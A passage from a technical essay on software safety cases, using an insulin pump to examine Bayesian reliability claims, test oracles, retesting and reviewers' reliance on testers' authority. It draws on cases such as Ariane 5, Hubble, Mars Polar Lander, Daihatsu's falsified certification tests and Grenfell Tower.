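According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that a protection system was faulty and typically demanded random testing to show a failure rate below 0.001. If the regulators had been 90 per cent confident that the system was fault-free, testing to 0.01 would have been enough, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The number of passed tests needed to support the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence would then fall from 2,995 to 299. Bloomfield and Rushby admit to "cutting a lot of corners" in this calculation. The full treatment has to justify separating the belief that the system is fault-free from the belief about its failure rate if it is faulty.

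A passed test should also change the assessor's confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference can update that confidence without a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the software is fault-free, and the method finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the pump's assessor has that 90 per cent confidence before seeing 400 passes on random tests. Let q be the failure rate per demand if the software is faulty after all. The probability that the next m demands also pass is:

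[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^(400 + m)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^400]

Nobody knows q, so we choose the value that gives the lowest result. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that the worst case always puts the whole 10 per cent of doubt on a single value of q rather than spreading it over many. The table compares the results with the prediction for an observer who knows only about the 400 passes.

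| Period ahead | Chance of no excessive dose, no other information | Lowest chance with 90% prior confidence | Worst value of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 demands (three days) | 50% | 97.4% | one in 560 |
| 4,000 demands (four weeks) | 9% | 92.7% | one in 1,600 |
| 52,560 demands (one year) | 0.8% | 90.4% | one in 10,500 |

The second row shows how the worst case arises. A fault that causes one failure in 1,600 demands has a 78 per cent chance of causing no failures in 400 tests, but only an 8 per cent chance of causing none in the next 4,000 demands. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a test to fail already, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause a failure in four weeks.

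The worst value of q changes with the period, so no single pessimistic assumption is safe for every prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution that also covers tests with failures. It describes the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because it depends on the statistical model, the observations and the claim. For example, the calculation for the pump still assumes independent demands. The paper reports earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

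Most of the 92.7 per cent comes from the prior. With no tests, the assessor could claim 90 per cent for any period, so the 400 passes remove about a quarter of the doubt over the next four weeks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe confidence in predictions up to about ten times the length of the tests as "well above" the starting confidence, which overstates a rise of 2.7 percentage points.

They apply the same reasoning to aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights, far too few to support a prediction about a billion. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months and the first few aircraft. If the flights in that period have no critical failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. A pump maker could similarly start with a few closely monitored patients, although the safety case for the first of them would rely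 almost entirely on the prior.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Somebody has to justify the 90 per cent. If the assessor had been only 50 per cent confident, the lowest chance of four safe weeks would be 60 per cent instead of 92.7, with the same test results. A developer under pressure could choose the prior that produces the answer it needs.

Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation, and they doubt that a good development method can usually provide one. Suppose a company has used its method n times and succeeded every time. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The pump's maker would need eight successes on similar projects to reach 90 per cent. It would also have to know that all eight products were fault-free, which years of use without an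 accident would not prove.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the confidence required is at least attainable. Without this kind of inference, a regulator who assumes that any fault will cause a failure would need 99.9999999 per cent confidence that an aircraft system has no faults, which they call completely implausible. Engineers can discuss a claim of 90 per cent confidence and support it with proofs, reviews and the rest of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may be hard to reach 90 per cent with their own methods for calculating confidence, and they expect the final decision to rest on human judgement of the whole case.

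This makes the size of the prior more reasonable, but it is not evidence that assessors' judgements are accurate. If they are accurate, about 90 of every 100 programs that assessors call 90 per cent likely to be fault-free should be fault-free. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to validate the step from confidence in fault-freeness to predictions of failure-free operation. He explains that ordinary data cannot validate it because safety-critical software should be so good that nobody expects to find faults after construction or failures in operation, which leaves little to count.

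The pump's team must at least avoid counting the 400 passes twice, first to justify the 90 per cent and then to update it. It should also take its own discoveries into account. When a tester finds five questions about the specification while planning nine tests, the team needs a good explanation for being 90 per cent confident that nothing else is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise a harder case, the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice because of design faults in its MCAS flight-control software. They argue that the crashes do not refute the method, because Boeing did not follow established safety requirements and the regulator's oversight was weak. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an assessor who trusted the paperwork would have started with a high prior for that aircraft too.

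### Calculating confidence in a whole argument

Some researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. An analyst assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the numbers into a degree of confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link the probabilities of related statements. Six used methods that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

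Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then looked for a variation that gave an implausible result. They found such a variation for nine of the twelve proposals, although Bloomfield and Rushby report it as all twelve. They could not reproduce the example for two of the remaining three, so the lack of a counterexample is little evidence that those methods are sound. The evidence for most of the proposals was an illustrative example with a believable answer, which cannot show that a method is reliable in general.

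A formula could overstate confidence. In one of the proposals, confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof. If the pump's team had a perfect proof based on a specification it knew to be wrong, an average with equal weights would still give a middling score. The proof should not raise confidence in the dose at all, because it shows only that the software follows the wrong rule.

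Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for approving a critical system. Their criticism applies to a prior of 90 per cent calculated with one of these formulas, but not to the zero-failure bound, which follows from its assumptions by simple algebra.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the formulas fail because they try to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. In their method, people first judge whether the argument is sound, and only then use a calculation to compare how strong the support is. A reviewer would therefore reject the argument from the wrong specification before any averaging. The separation is sensible, but in 2025 they still described trying the method on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples as future work.

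## Showing that the tests were properly performed

The coverage figures, the zero-failure bound and the likelihood ratios all depend on the pump having really passed 400 tests. The second critical question is whether it did. If the testers ran the wrong software, or a faulty rig recorded every dose as 2 units, the tests support nothing, even if they were well chosen.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, lists six ways software testing can fail to support a claim. Two, badly defined test cases and imperfect coverage, concern the choice of tests. The other four concern how the tests are performed: a faulty oracle, testers who depart from the procedure, testers who accidentally test a different version of the software, and corruption of the results between collection and analysis.

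A team can search for such problems systematically. Hawkins and Kelly treat testing as a process with inputs and resources, and apply guidewords to each. The guidewords come from HAZOP, a method of finding hazards in chemical plants by asking what would happen if a pipe had "no" flow, "less" flow or something "other than" the intended liquid. For test tools, "less" could mean a rig so unreliable that it reports success when the function is missing. For test cases, "other than" could mean that somebody defined the required output wrongly. The team then has to argue that each deviation did not happen, and support that argument with evidence about the testing itself, such as an audit.

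### The same version

The test results have to come from the software that patients will receive. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly draw evidence of this from configuration control, which means recording which version of every part went into a product.

A version number is a weak record of what was tested. Two engineers can compile version 3.2 with different settings and get programs that behave differently. The value of maxDose may also sit in a settings file that someone can edit without touching the program. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a whole file, is better because in practice any change to the file changes the code. The rig can log the hashes of the program and its settings at the start of every test, and a reviewer can compare them in minutes with the hashes from a pump on the production line. If they differ, the team can't use the 400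 results until it has explained the difference.

### An environment that matches where it matters

No test environment matches real use exactly. The pump's simulator supplies each reading instantly, so it cannot reveal a fault that occurs only when a sensor responds late. A useful record lists the differences between the test set-up and the real pump and explains why each one cannot affect the result. The team can support the list by running a sample of the tests on both the simulator and the pump.

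A list like this might have saved the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions reported the following month. The rocket's two inertial reference units, which track its position and motion, used software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits available, and both units shut down.

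The engineers had simulated the whole guidance system, but they used a software model instead of the real inertial units, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The separate tests of the units had not used Ariane 5's trajectory, which was missing from the units' specification. Neither set of tests therefore showed how the real units would behave on that trajectory. When investigators ran the units' software with data from the flight, they reproduced the failure. A list of differences would have included "model in place of real inertial units", with "already qualified" as the reason, and a reviewer could then have asked which trajectory the units had been qualified for. The case also bears on the first critical question, because nobody had chosen a test with the right trajectory.

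### Instruments and tools

Testers calibrate a measuring instrument by comparing it with a known standard. For the pump, they might weigh the liquid from 100 pulses on a balance with a current certificate and compare the result with the rig's count. They should make this check before and after a series of tests. If the second check fails, every result obtained since the first check is in doubt.

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a main mirror that its makers had polished very precisely to the wrong shape. A NASA board led by Lew Allen traced the error to the null corrector, an optical instrument used to check the mirror's shape during polishing. One of the instrument's lenses was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Technicians had set the spacing with a measuring rod, and the light meant to locate the end of the rod had reflected off a cap on it instead.

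Nobody had independently checked the finished instrument. Two less precise instruments indicated an error in the mirror, but the makers dismissed those results because they trusted the null corrector more. An independent measurement of the lens spacing would have exposed the fault, as would a rule that someone must explain any disagreement between instruments before accepting the mirror. Sun (2012), in *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, similarly proposes a structured search for inconsistencies between the models that engineers use to analyse safety, to find the inadequate ones.

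Software tools need checking too. Tool qualification means gathering evidence that a tool is reliable enough for how a team uses it. DO-178C, the aviation guidance, calls for qualification when a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Its requirements are stricter for a tool that could put an error into the product, such as a code generator, than for one that could only miss an error, such as a program that compares actual doses with expected ones.

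A report from a qualified tool can still be misleading. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* gives four reasons to doubt a report of no errors from static analysis, which examines code without running it. The tool may be unable to detect some errors, the engineers may have used it incorrectly, they may not have run it on all the code, or a person reviewing its warnings may have overlooked a real error. Qualification mostly addresses the first. Addressing the others requires the tool's settings, a list of the files it processed and the reason for dismissing each warning.

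### Procedures that testers followed

A test procedure states the starting conditions, the steps and the expected result. Someone other than its writer should review it before the tests begin, when it is still easy to correct. After the tests, the team needs evidence that the testers followed the procedure, such as a log from the rig or a signed record of each step and each deviation.

Small deviations from the procedure can matter. Suppose the procedure requires 20 pump tests in a row so that the day's total of insulin builds up, but the tester restarts the pump after each test for convenience, which resets the total to zero. The conflict between the pump's two dose limits can then never appear, although the results look as the procedure's author intended. A log of restarts would reveal the change, but it would not show whether the testers knew enough to see its importance or were free to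 report it.

### The oracle

Even a properly executed test is of no use without a way to recognise a wrong answer. Whatever is used to judge the answers is called the test oracle, and it may be a person, a formula, a reference program or a rule. Many programs have no easy and reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is known as the oracle problem. People often write a program because they cannot easily work out the answers themselves.

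For the pump, a computer can easily check the rule "no dose above 4 units". That rule suits the claim about maxDose, but a dose of 4 units would pass even if the patient needed 1. To check that each dose is correct, the team needs the expected dose for every test. A second programmer could write a reference program from the specification, and the team could compare the two programs' outputs. If one program rounds 2.5 up and the other rounds it down, the comparison will reveal that the specification lacks a rounding rule. It will not reveal an error if both programmers misread the specification in the same way.

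When nobody knows the correct outputs, testers can also check a relation between outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. Under Sommerville's rules, a higher latest reading should never produce a smaller dose if everything else stays the same. A tester can run pairs of cases and look for violations without calculating the correct doses. But this check would miss a fault that doubled every dose, because the doses would still be in the right order.

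An imperfect oracle weakens the statistical claim by an amount we can calculate. Let p be the true failure rate and c the share of failures that the oracle notices. A test then appears to fail with probability c × p, so 400 apparent passes put a bound on c × p and not on p:

c × p ≤ 0.0075, so p ≤ 0.0075 / c

If the oracle notices only half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.0075 / 0.5 = 0.015.

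| Share of failures noticed | Bound on the failure rate from 400 passes | Excessive doses a day at that rate | Passes needed to restore the bound of 0.0075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0075 | 1.1 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.0083 | 1.2 | about 445 |
| 50% | 0.015 | 2.2 | about 800 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 11 | about 4,000 |

The last column assumes that the oracle misses failures at random, as a tired person reading a printout might. More tests can make up for such misses, but many oracles miss the same kind of failure every time. If the rig counts two pulses as one whenever they come close together, it will miss every overdose of that kind, and four million tests will be no better than 400. Detecting those overdoses requires a different oracle, such as weighing the liquid.

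A team can estimate c by planting errors. If it plants 50 wrong doses in the results and the oracle catches them all, then by the same arithmetic as for the pump's tests, the oracle misses no more than about 6 per cent of such errors, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound on the pump's failure rate then becomes 0.0075 / 0.94, or about 0.008. The team can claim only 90 per cent confidence in that figure, because it combines two statements that each hold at 95 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since catching fifty doses of 99 units would show only that the oracle can recognise an absurd dose.

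### Every result, including failures and repeats

A report of "400 tests, no dose above maxDose" may mean that only 400 tests were run, or that 412 were run and 400 passed. Suppose that 12 tests failed, the tester blamed a loose cable, and repeats of all 12 passed. If the cable was not the cause, the pump failed in 12 of its first 400 tests, or 3 per cent, which is four times the bound the team wants to quote.

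Repeating a failed test is especially misleading when the fault is intermittent. If a test fails half the time and the tester runs it up to three times, stopping at the first pass, the probability of recording a pass is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 per cent. An honest tester may do this, because each repeat can seem a reasonable way to rule out a problem with the rig.

The rig should log every test automatically and number it when it starts rather than when it finishes, so that a reviewer can notice missing or unfinished entries and ask about them. For each failure that the team has set aside, the log should point to evidence of the cause, such as a photograph of a faulty cable and a measurement that shows the fault. A reviewer can check for data corruption between collection and analysis by recalculating the summary from the raw files.

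### Tests rerun after changes

A change to the software, the hardware or the rig can make earlier results obsolete. After a change, the team should rerun every test or explain why the change could not affect the tests the team skipped. The record of this is a list of dated changes, matched to the test dates.

The Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in December 1999, shows how much it can matter to omit one repeat of a test. The official account is *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a special review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground and trigger the shutdown of the descent engines. The sensors could also produce a brief false signal when the legs sprang open, high above the surface. The software should have ignored these early signals, but it kept them in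 memory. When it began checking for touchdown at an altitude of 40 metres, it would have found the stored signal, switched off the engines and let the lander fall.

Before launch, the engineers ran a system test in which the legs opened. But the touchdown sensors were wrongly wired because of a design error, so the false signals did not show up, and nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring. NASA's independent assessment team named inadequate software design and systems test as the underlying cause (SpaceNews, *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). A dated list of changes, set beside the tests, would have shown that the sensors' wiring was corrected after the leg test and that no other leg test followed.

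The lander sent no data from its descent. The review board found "compelling evidence" of early engine shutdown, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, but it could not rule out six other explanations, including a failed heat shield and an unsurvivable landing site. The flaw in the testing is therefore better established than its role in the loss. *NASA's Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998) (2001)* notes another flaw: neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the lander would withstand false signals from the sensors, although engineers knew that the sensors produced them. A test designed around such a requirement would have checked for these signals. The leg test could have revealed them only by chance, and the wiring error prevented that.

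### Separating the system from the evidence

A safety case that includes all these records can become unreadable. Researchers at the University of York have worked on this problem for two decades, mainly by separating what the evidence establishes about the system from the reasons for trusting the evidence.

In the earlier work, Weaver and colleagues distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets a safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound. The pump's 400 results are direct evidence, and its hashes and calibration certificates are backing evidence. Every claim at the bottom of the argument normally needs both. Sun and Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, add the idea of an evidence assertion, the minimal claim that someone can draw from the source data. The pump's result claim is an example.

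Hawkins and colleagues go further and write two arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system that belong to the causal chain leading to a hazard. A separate confidence argument covers whether to believe those claims. A rig's calibration certificate neither causes nor prevents an overdose, so it belongs in the confidence argument. In a GSN diagram, a small black rectangle on a link marks each place where the safety argument relies on the confidence argument. For the pump, one would sit on the link between the claim "no dose exceeded maxDose" and the circle for the test records.

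The confidence argument at that point has to show that the records are trustworthy and that they are appropriate for the claim, which correspond roughly to Yuan and Kelly's second and first critical questions, respectively. For each requirement, the team gives its reasons for confidence, lists the remaining gaps in its knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and argues that those gaps are acceptable. The boundary between the two requirements is not sharp. Hawkins and Kelly treat the use of the correct version as a matter of relevance, whereas Hawkins and colleagues put it under trustworthiness in their insulin pump example. It matters little which requirement covers the version, as long as someone checks it.

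Hawkins and colleagues separate the two arguments because writers of a single argument tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The document grows, the link to the hazards gets lost and weak points become easy to overlook. They report that separate arguments were clearer and that the core safety argument became shorter, though they base this only on "preliminary experience". However, a busy reader may approve the short safety argument and never open the other one.

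In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) try to generate the confidence argument automatically. They compiled factors that affect trust in evidence, such as the process, people and tools behind it, from interviews with safety experts and 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. An assessor grades each factor, and may split a judgement between "good" and "excellent" or leave part of it blank to express ignorance. A program then combines the grades into an overall figure. This figure is open to the same doubts as those produced by other formulas for calculating confidence. Nair and colleagues evaluated their tool with a questionnaire about whether users would accept it, which cannot show that its figures are right. The list of factors is useful to a reviewer even without the calculation.

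### How much proof to ask for

A reviewer could ask for further evidence to support each of these records. The calibration certificate depends on a balance that needs its own certificate, and the log depends on a program that somebody has to qualify. In their pump example, Hawkins and colleagues even consider whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. A small manufacturer could reasonably object that proving it tested the pump will cost more than the tests themselves.

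Hawkins and colleagues accept that a team could keep collecting such evidence forever. They would stop breaking down a claim when no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence supports it, and would match the effort on each remaining doubt to its risk, which depends on how likely the doubt is to be justified and how much it would damage the safety argument. The word processor needs little scrutiny because nobody has reported such a defect and tests of the finished pump would reveal a serious error in the document anyway.

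Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna recommend analysing this sensitivity before anyone issues the safety case. In their example, the analysis might show that confidence in the top claim would collapse if one engineer, John Smith, could not operate a certain device properly. The team would then check his competence and, if it was lacking, have a colleague check his work. For the pump, a wrong software version would invalidate all the test results, and checking the version takes minutes, so that check should come first. An oracle that missed half the failures would double the bound on the failure rate, so spending a day planting errors to test the oracle is justified. A misprint in the log of display messages would not affect the claim about doses.

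The reply is sound, but it relies on the team's judgement of which doubts are likely, and that judgement can fail in the same way as the tests. Hubble's makers considered the null corrector their most reliable instrument, so a team that checked only what it distrusted would not have checked it. It is safer to ask first how much of the case depends on each item, and to skip a check because an error seems unlikely only when little depends on that item.

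A team can also reduce how much depends on the records. Hawkins and colleagues list design changes among the ways to deal with a doubt, such as adding a hardware backup where nobody can show that the software is good enough. A mechanical stop that prevented the pump from delivering more than 4 units in ten minutes would protect the patient even if the oracle had missed an excessive dose. The team would have to test the stop and record those tests too, but the stop would be a simple mechanism with a single function.

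## Relying on the testers' competence, authority and independence

Even with complete records, a reviewer still has to trust the people who kept them. To answer the question of whether the testers performed the tests properly, Yuan and Kelly suggest an argument from authority. It appeals to the testers' experience and to their use of best-practice tools, techniques and methods. Yuan and Kelly give the suggestion one sentence and no example. For the pump, with invented details, the argument might read:

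- The lead tester has tested infusion pumps for eight years.
- She states that her team performed all 400 tests properly.
- The team used a calibrated rig and followed a standard test process.
- Therefore, the team plausibly performed the tests properly.

This combines two arguments. The tester's experience and her statement fit Walton's scheme for expert opinion. The appeal to the rig and the process fits Yuan and Kelly's development-process scheme. A reviewer should question the two separately, because a tester may be an expert following a bad process or a novice misapplying a good one.

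### Walton's questions for the lead tester

1. Expertise: how credible is she as an expert? Eight years is a length of time, so a reviewer should also ask what faults she has found in those years.
2. Field: do these tests fall within her field? If she spent the eight years measuring flow through needles, she may not know how software keeps a running total.
3. Opinion: what exactly did she state? "Testing is complete" does not imply that every test followed the procedure.
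4. Trustworthiness: would she report a failure? The answer may depend on whether her bonus is tied to the launch date.
5. Consistency: do the technician and the second tester give the same account?
6. Backup evidence: what does her statement rest on? If she was present for only 50 of the 400 tests, she is relying on colleagues for the other 350.

Much of her statement needs no expertise, since anyone in the room could say whether the team restarted the pump between tests. Walton and Macagno list argument from expert opinion separately from argument from position to know, and for events at the rig she is someone in a position to know. Her eight years matter when she judges that a restart was harmless, but they do not make her a better witness to the restart itself.

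### Three questions about the process

The development-process scheme has its own critical questions. Does the process apply to this situation? Were the people who carried out the activity experienced enough? Were they short of time or money?

Yuan and Kelly's own example falls short on the first. It concludes that the pump's testers carried out all the tests properly because they used ASTM D1585 for all of them. Yuan and Kelly describe this standard as a guide for "Integrity Testing of Porous Medical Packages". Judging by that title, it might help with the pump's sterile packaging, but it has no bearing on insulin doses. A reviewer who saw only the standard's number might not notice the mismatch.

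The question about experience covers everyone who did the work, whereas Walton's question covers only the person who vouches for it. If trainees ran the tests on the night shift, the lead tester's eight years of experience are little evidence that those tests were done well.

A reviewer can use arithmetic to partly check whether the testers had enough time. A test on a real pump takes at least twenty minutes, so 400 tests take at least 133 hours. If the team had one rig and two 40-hour weeks, it could have run at most 240 tests properly.

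### Skill, mandate and independence

The word "authority" can mean a person's skill, a formal mandate to test or approve something, or independence from the developer. Walton and Macagno report that students often confuse arguments from expert opinion with appeals to authority that do not rest on expert knowledge. Shapiro, Mesmer and colleagues separate two of these meanings in *Towards a Tool for Managing Validation Arguments in Systems Engineering*. They ask whether an expert giving an opinion is relevant to the claim, and whether a person making a declaration has the authority to make it. For example, a quality manager may have the authority to declare the pump's testing closed, but the manager's signature is not evidence that the rig counted the pulses correctly.

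An independent tester may have less to gain from a pass and is less likely to repeat the developer's misreading of the specification. A colleague on the developer's team can also avoid repeating the misreading, but may have as much to gain from a pass if the same manager sets both people's deadlines.

DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, treats verification as independent when someone other than the item's developer checks it, or when a tool does an equivalent check. The checker may work for the same manager as the developer. The more severe a possible failure, the more objectives require independence, from 2 of 26 at level D to 30 of 71 at level A. At level A, the independent checks include whether the test procedures are correct and whether the team has explained any discrepancies in the results. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority, as well as the independence,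 to ensure that problems are corrected.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets grades of independence for the people who assess functional safety, not for those who run the tests. For the design and construction of a system at safety integrity level 1, an independent person may make the assessment. At level 4, the assessor must be an independent organisation, with separate management and resources. At the levels between, the choice depends on factors such as the complexity and novelty of the design. Even an independent organisation may be influenced by wanting to keep the developer as a client.

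### What an appeal to authority is worth

Reviewers need to rely on authority because they can't repeat every test. A crash test, for example, destroys the car and requires a laboratory that few reviewers have. Judging whether a deviation from the procedure mattered also takes skill that the reviewer may lack. A reviewer who trusted no tester would have no reason to trust whoever repeated the tests either.

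The weakness of relying on a tester's reputation is that it reflects how she usually works, not what happened in these tests. Suppose her team performs 99.5 per cent of tests properly and its mistakes are independent. In 400 tests it will make two mistakes on average, and the chance that it makes none is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, about 13 per cent. So a reviewer who rightly trusts the team could still be wrong to believe that it performed every test properly.

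Repeating a sample of the tests reduces the need for trust. If the team faked 40 of the 400 tests, a reviewer who repeats 20 at random has an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the fakes. If only two tests went wrong, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 10 per cent. A sample is therefore much better at exposing widespread misconduct than at finding an isolated mistake. Repeating 20 tests would take one pump less than seven hours. The simulator could repeat the dose calculation for all 400 in under a second, so the team has little excuse for appealing to authority on that part.

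### Daihatsu's certification tests

In April 2023 the carmaker Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, admitted wrongdoing in side-collision tests on four models for overseas markets. According to Daihatsu (2023), an internal report brought the matter to light. An independent committee then found 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines (Toyota, *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications*, 2023). The earliest dated from 1989, and Fortune (2023) reported that their number had increased from 2014.

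*自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), the report of an expert panel convened by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes misconduct by some testers in vehicle approval. In some crash tests, they had modified the car so that a timer set off the airbag. In a production car, a sensor has to detect the collision first, so these tests could not show whether the sensor would work. In some brake tests, staff used the wrong conditions, such as speed or tyre pressure, and wrote the documents as if they had followed the rules.

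Expertise had made Daihatsu's testers harder to supervise, and a lack of specialist skill was not the main problem. Among the causes, the panel lists that the work was so specialised that it had come to depend on particular individuals, and that managers understood too little of it to check them. Development schedules were also too rigid to absorb a failed test. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, described intense pressure to pass crash tests at the first attempt so that fewer cars were destroyed. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* quotes his summary of the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven". The panel found no case of a manager ordering the misconduct at any of the companies it examined.

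Some Daihatsu staff had told themselves that the cars were safe anyway, and for most of the irregularities they may have been right. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), a notice about the company's findings, covers 142 irregularities in applications for Japanese approval. Daihatsu checked them all and reported a possible breach of the standards in only one. Toyota adds that an outside firm, TÜV Rheinland Japan, confirmed that the other results were valid. Daihatsu found the exception when it repeated tests in which staff had used a non-production airbag controller. The airbags protected the occupants well enough, but the new tests also revealed a fault that nobody had been trying to hide, which was that the doors on one model, sold under two names, might not unlock after a side collision.

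According to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024), the ministry's inspectors found 14 more irregularities, and the ministry announced its own tests for all 156 rather than relying on the company's assurance alone. It revoked the approval of three truck models, and a national laboratory later found that they did not meet the standard for preventing fuel leaks in rear collisions. This does not necessarily contradict Daihatsu's check, which had not covered the 14 irregularities that the inspectors found.

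eNCA's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* reports that Daihatsu apologized for betraying its customers' trust, and that both Daihatsu and Toyota said they knew of no accidents resulting from the falsification. Toyota said it regretted that developing cars for it might have overburdened Daihatsu, and promised to help reform the company. In 2024 Toyota had to report misconduct of its own, which according to MLIT also included setting off an airbag with a timer.

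### Cladding tests and Grenfell Tower

Daihatsu's testers worked for the developer. An outside body had conducted an important test in the case of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, discusses Celotex, which made most of the insulation boards used in the tower's refurbishment.

In 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) tested a cladding system for Celotex that contained the company's RS5000 insulation. The system also contained two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, placed where they helped it to pass, and the test report did not mention them. The inquiry found that Celotex had acted "with the complicity of BRE" and had "embarked on a dishonest scheme" to mislead its customers, as quoted by The Independent. A customer who read that the system had passed would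 have thought it had done so without those boards.

BRE was the government's national centre for building science until it was privatised in 1997. It had expertise, a recognised role in testing and management separate from Celotex's, so it could have met a requirement for an independent organisation. But the inquiry concluded that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests", as Inside Housing reported. The inquiry also criticised BRE's poor reporting and lack of scientific rigour.

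The Grenfell inquiry accused Arconic, whose French subsidiary made the tower's cladding panels, of withholding information about how the product performed in fires. In a statement reproduced in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, the company rejected any claim that it had sold an unsafe product. It said that third-party bodies regularly tested its materials, that the reports were public and that it had misled nobody. This reply is partly an appeal to authority. To check it, a reviewer would need a list of every test the company commissioned, with the date each report became available to customers.

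### Records that a reviewer can check

An appeal to authority becomes evidence about particular tests when each part of it points to a record that could prove it wrong. The pump's team might provide these:

| Claim about the testers | Record | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| They are competent. | Results of a trial, before the 400 tests, in which a colleague planted faults for them to find | Plant another fault and watch them work. |
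| They ran these tests themselves. | Names and times from the rig's log-in system | Compare a few dates with the staff leave calendar. |
| They had enough time. | The original schedule and every revision | Multiply the number of tests by the shortest possible duration. |
| They could report bad news. | Failures they reported on earlier projects, and what managers did about them | Ask a tester what happened after one of the failures. |
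| They were independent. | Reporting lines, contracts and fees | See whether anyone's pay or future work depended on a pass. |
| They described the test fully. | Photographs and a parts list for the pump and the rig | Compare them with a pump from the production line. |

A parts list made by someone outside the test team would have recorded the magnesium oxide boards and the airbag timer. A reviewer should worry when a team reports no failures in eight years, because the team may have learned not to report them.

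The Japanese panel recommends similar measures, including separate departments for development and certification, automatic recording of test data and a safe way for staff to report misconduct. But people can stage what a reviewer sees. In a series of cases that began with Nissan in 2017, carmakers had let staff without an inspector's qualification carry out final inspections. They hid this by taking those staff off the line on the days of official visits. The ministry now carries out its audits without notice.

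### Where the supporting arguments can stop

A reviewer can ask a further question about each of these records, such as who can vouch for the colleague who planted the faults. The reviewer can reasonably stop at evidence that does not depend on the word of the people under review. The simplest example is a fact the reviewer can observe, such as the dose delivered by a pump that the reviewer picked and tested.

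Questioning can also stop when sources that are unlikely to share a mistake or a motive agree. If the rig's log records 900 units of insulin but the stockroom's records show that only 300 were issued, at least one record is wrong. If the records agree, the tester would have needed help from the stockroom staff to invent the tests.

The chain can also stop at an institution with its own legal duties, if someone outside it checks a sample of its work. A test house's certificate is a poor place to stop if the developer chose the test house, pays its fees and supplied the only description of the product. The reviewer also should not accept a manager's reference for the lead tester if the manager knows her work only from her own reports, because the reference then still relies on her word.

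The Japanese panel proposes that the ministry take cars from production lines after approval and test them again, more often where a company's internal controls look weak. A regulator could similarly choose a few finished insulin pumps and pay an outside laboratory to repeat twenty of the 400 tests. The laboratory might make mistakes too, but they would hide an excessive dose only if they favoured the developer on tests the developer did not choose.

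## Reviewing the argument and adding other evidence

A reviewer who has read the records and repeated a sample of the tests still has to decide what to do with the claim. Yuan and Kelly supply two critical questions but no procedure for reaching a decision. A reviewer can build one around the questions in five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that a single observation could refute it, naming the software version, the operating conditions and the limit.
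2. Ask how rigorous the tests were and whether the testers performed them properly.
3. Record each answer next to the evidence for it, such as the log itself and not a summary of the log.
4. List every defeater that is still open.
5. Accept the claim, narrow it or reject it.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) requires someone in the fourth step to defeat each defeater in turn or show that it poses negligible risk. The assessor may accept a defeater that poses negligible risk as a residual doubt.

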